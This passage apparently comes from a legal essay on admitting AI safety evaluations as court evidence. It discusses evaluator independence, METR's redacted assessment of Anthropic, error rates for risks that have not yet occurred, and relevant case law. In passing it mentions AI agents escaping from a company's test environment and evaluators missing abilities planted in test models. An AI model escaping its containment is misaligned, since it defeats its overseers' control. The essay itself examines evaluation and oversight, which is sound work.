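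A judge would probably decide the case without a jury. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that there is no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. The same judge would then decide both whether an evaluation is admissible and how much weight it deserves, and might prefer to admit a weak evaluation and give it little weight. That makes exclusion less likely, but the evidence would still need to be reliable.

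### The order of a challenge

If California offered an evaluation of OpenAI's newest model to prove that the company's testing is still unsafe, OpenAI's lawyers should first raise the objections that could show the whole evaluation is irrelevant.

The company might argue that the evaluators tested the wrong model. A company may sell a model with safeguards, test it without them and change it every few weeks. In this case, the state would need results for the experimental version, because the public one was not involved in the attack. A ChatGPT user who sued would instead need results for the public version, and a test without its safeguards could exaggerate the danger. Cen and colleagues point out that a developer may update or withdraw a model before anyone can examine the version that caused the harm. The evaluator therefore needs a record of the exact version, the prompts and the tools,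 and the plaintiff should ask the court early to order the company to preserve the model.

The next objection is that the tasks do not fit the legal claim. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that finds flaws in practice software has shown one of the skills an attacker would need. An expert would have to explain what else a real attack requires and whether the model can do it. In the OpenAI case, tasks that required agents to escape from a copy of the company's test environment would fit the claim much better than a general hacking test.

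Courts have sometimes accepted a poor fit if the decision-maker is warned about it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider a proprietary score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, although no study had validated it on Wisconsin's population. The court required written notice of this and other limitations. The case is a loose precedent because the usual rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, and a warning does not give the size of the error.

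Lawyers would also ask who ran the test and who paid for it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among evaluators' requirements and specifies that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A company's finding that its own model is dangerous is more credible than a finding that the model is safe, because reporting danger goes against the company's commercial interest.

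Complete independence may be impossible, because an outsider can test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission or a court order. Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. A party that cannot see a model's internal workings might learn enough by querying it, given sufficient computing power and records of how people used it. This is often a good substitute in a capability evaluation, which concerns what the model does.

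### The redactions in METR's assessment

A judge or an opposing expert would want to see the evidence behind the result, but it might not be available. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic is a clear example, because the company redacted most of the key evidence. The evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

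METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. This matters because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to put it together.

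The House of Commons committee tried to get the missing material and failed. White told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in a letter that the information was too commercially sensitive to provide. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing.

An earlier review had the opposite problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but made no redactions. However, their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the company's internal report. A court might have to choose between an evaluator with extensive access who can explain little of what they saw and one who had less access but can explain everything.

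Unlike the committee, a court can order a company to hand over evidence under a protective order, as the New Jersey court did with TrueAllele's source code. California law protects trade secrets unless doing so would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice. If Anthropic offered METR's conclusions in its own defense, a judge should not let it withhold the basis for them. If a state offered them against Anthropic, the company's objection that they lacked support would be weak, because the company itself had removed that support. In an agency hearing, *Biestek* might allow the conclusions into evidence even without the data.

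### How strong a conclusion the evidence supports

Even if an evaluation withstands these objections, it may not support everything the expert wants to say. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR based the estimate partly on a combined index of test scores.

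| Analysis of the test scores | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Every figure here is above 1, so the data support expert testimony that progress has sped up. They give less support to testimony that it has doubled, and none to testimony that all of Anthropic's research has doubled in speed, because the index covers only well-specified tasks. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. A judge could admit the claim that progress has sped up and exclude the 80 percent figure as too speculative.

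The conclusion in a developer's own report can also go beyond the evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed. Under *Sargon*, that would be an argument for excluding the conclusion, not merely for giving it less weight.

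### Risks that have not happened yet

One objection is that courts should not demand a known error rate for a harm that has not yet occurred. If there has been no AI-assisted biological attack, no one can count how often evaluators correctly predicted one. Cotra writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. A strict rule would keep the evidence out until people had died, and companies would benefit from not doing the research that could establish an error rate.

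Courts have accepted a version of this argument. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld limits on lead in gasoline without requiring proof that lead from cars had already made people ill. But the court was reviewing a regulation and gave the agency considerable deference. A state that accuses a company of breaking the law has to prove its case, and as with bite marks, the difficulty of doing an experiment is not evidence that the expert is right.

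State courts that use the Frye test have also admitted expert testimony when data were scarce. In *Donaldson v. Central Illinois Public Service Co.* (2002), several children living near a former gas plant had developed neuroblastoma, a rare cancer. Their experts had no studies directly linking coal tar to the disease, so they extrapolated from similar substances and illnesses. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld admission of their testimony because extrapolation is an accepted method when direct research is limited.

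In *Parker v. Mobil Oil* (2006), a man who had worked at gas stations blamed his leukemia on benzene in gasoline. New York's highest court wrote that an expert does not always have to measure exposure precisely, but it excluded his experts' testimony because they had relied on general words such as "frequent" and "excessive" without a method for estimating how much benzene he had taken in. An evaluator who could only call a model's risk "significant" would have the same weakness.

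These rulings suggest a reasonable answer to the objection. Without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, an evaluator can measure how often the model completes a defined set of tasks, how much the result changes with different prompts and graders, and how often evaluators miss an ability that researchers planted in a test model. The expert can then give a range and limit the opinion to what the tests covered. For example, an expert in the OpenAI case might testify that the model escaped from 12 of 40 copies of the company's current test environment. The state could then argue that the environment is unsafe without estimating the probability of another attack.

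A judge could exclude an expert's honest estimate if its range is too wide to help the court, for example, that a model raises the risk of an attack by somewhere between nothing and a factor of 100. The narrower claim may also fall short of what the law requires. Proof that agents can escape from a test environment might justify an order to improve that environment, but it would not show that OpenAI's earlier public statements were false when the company made them.
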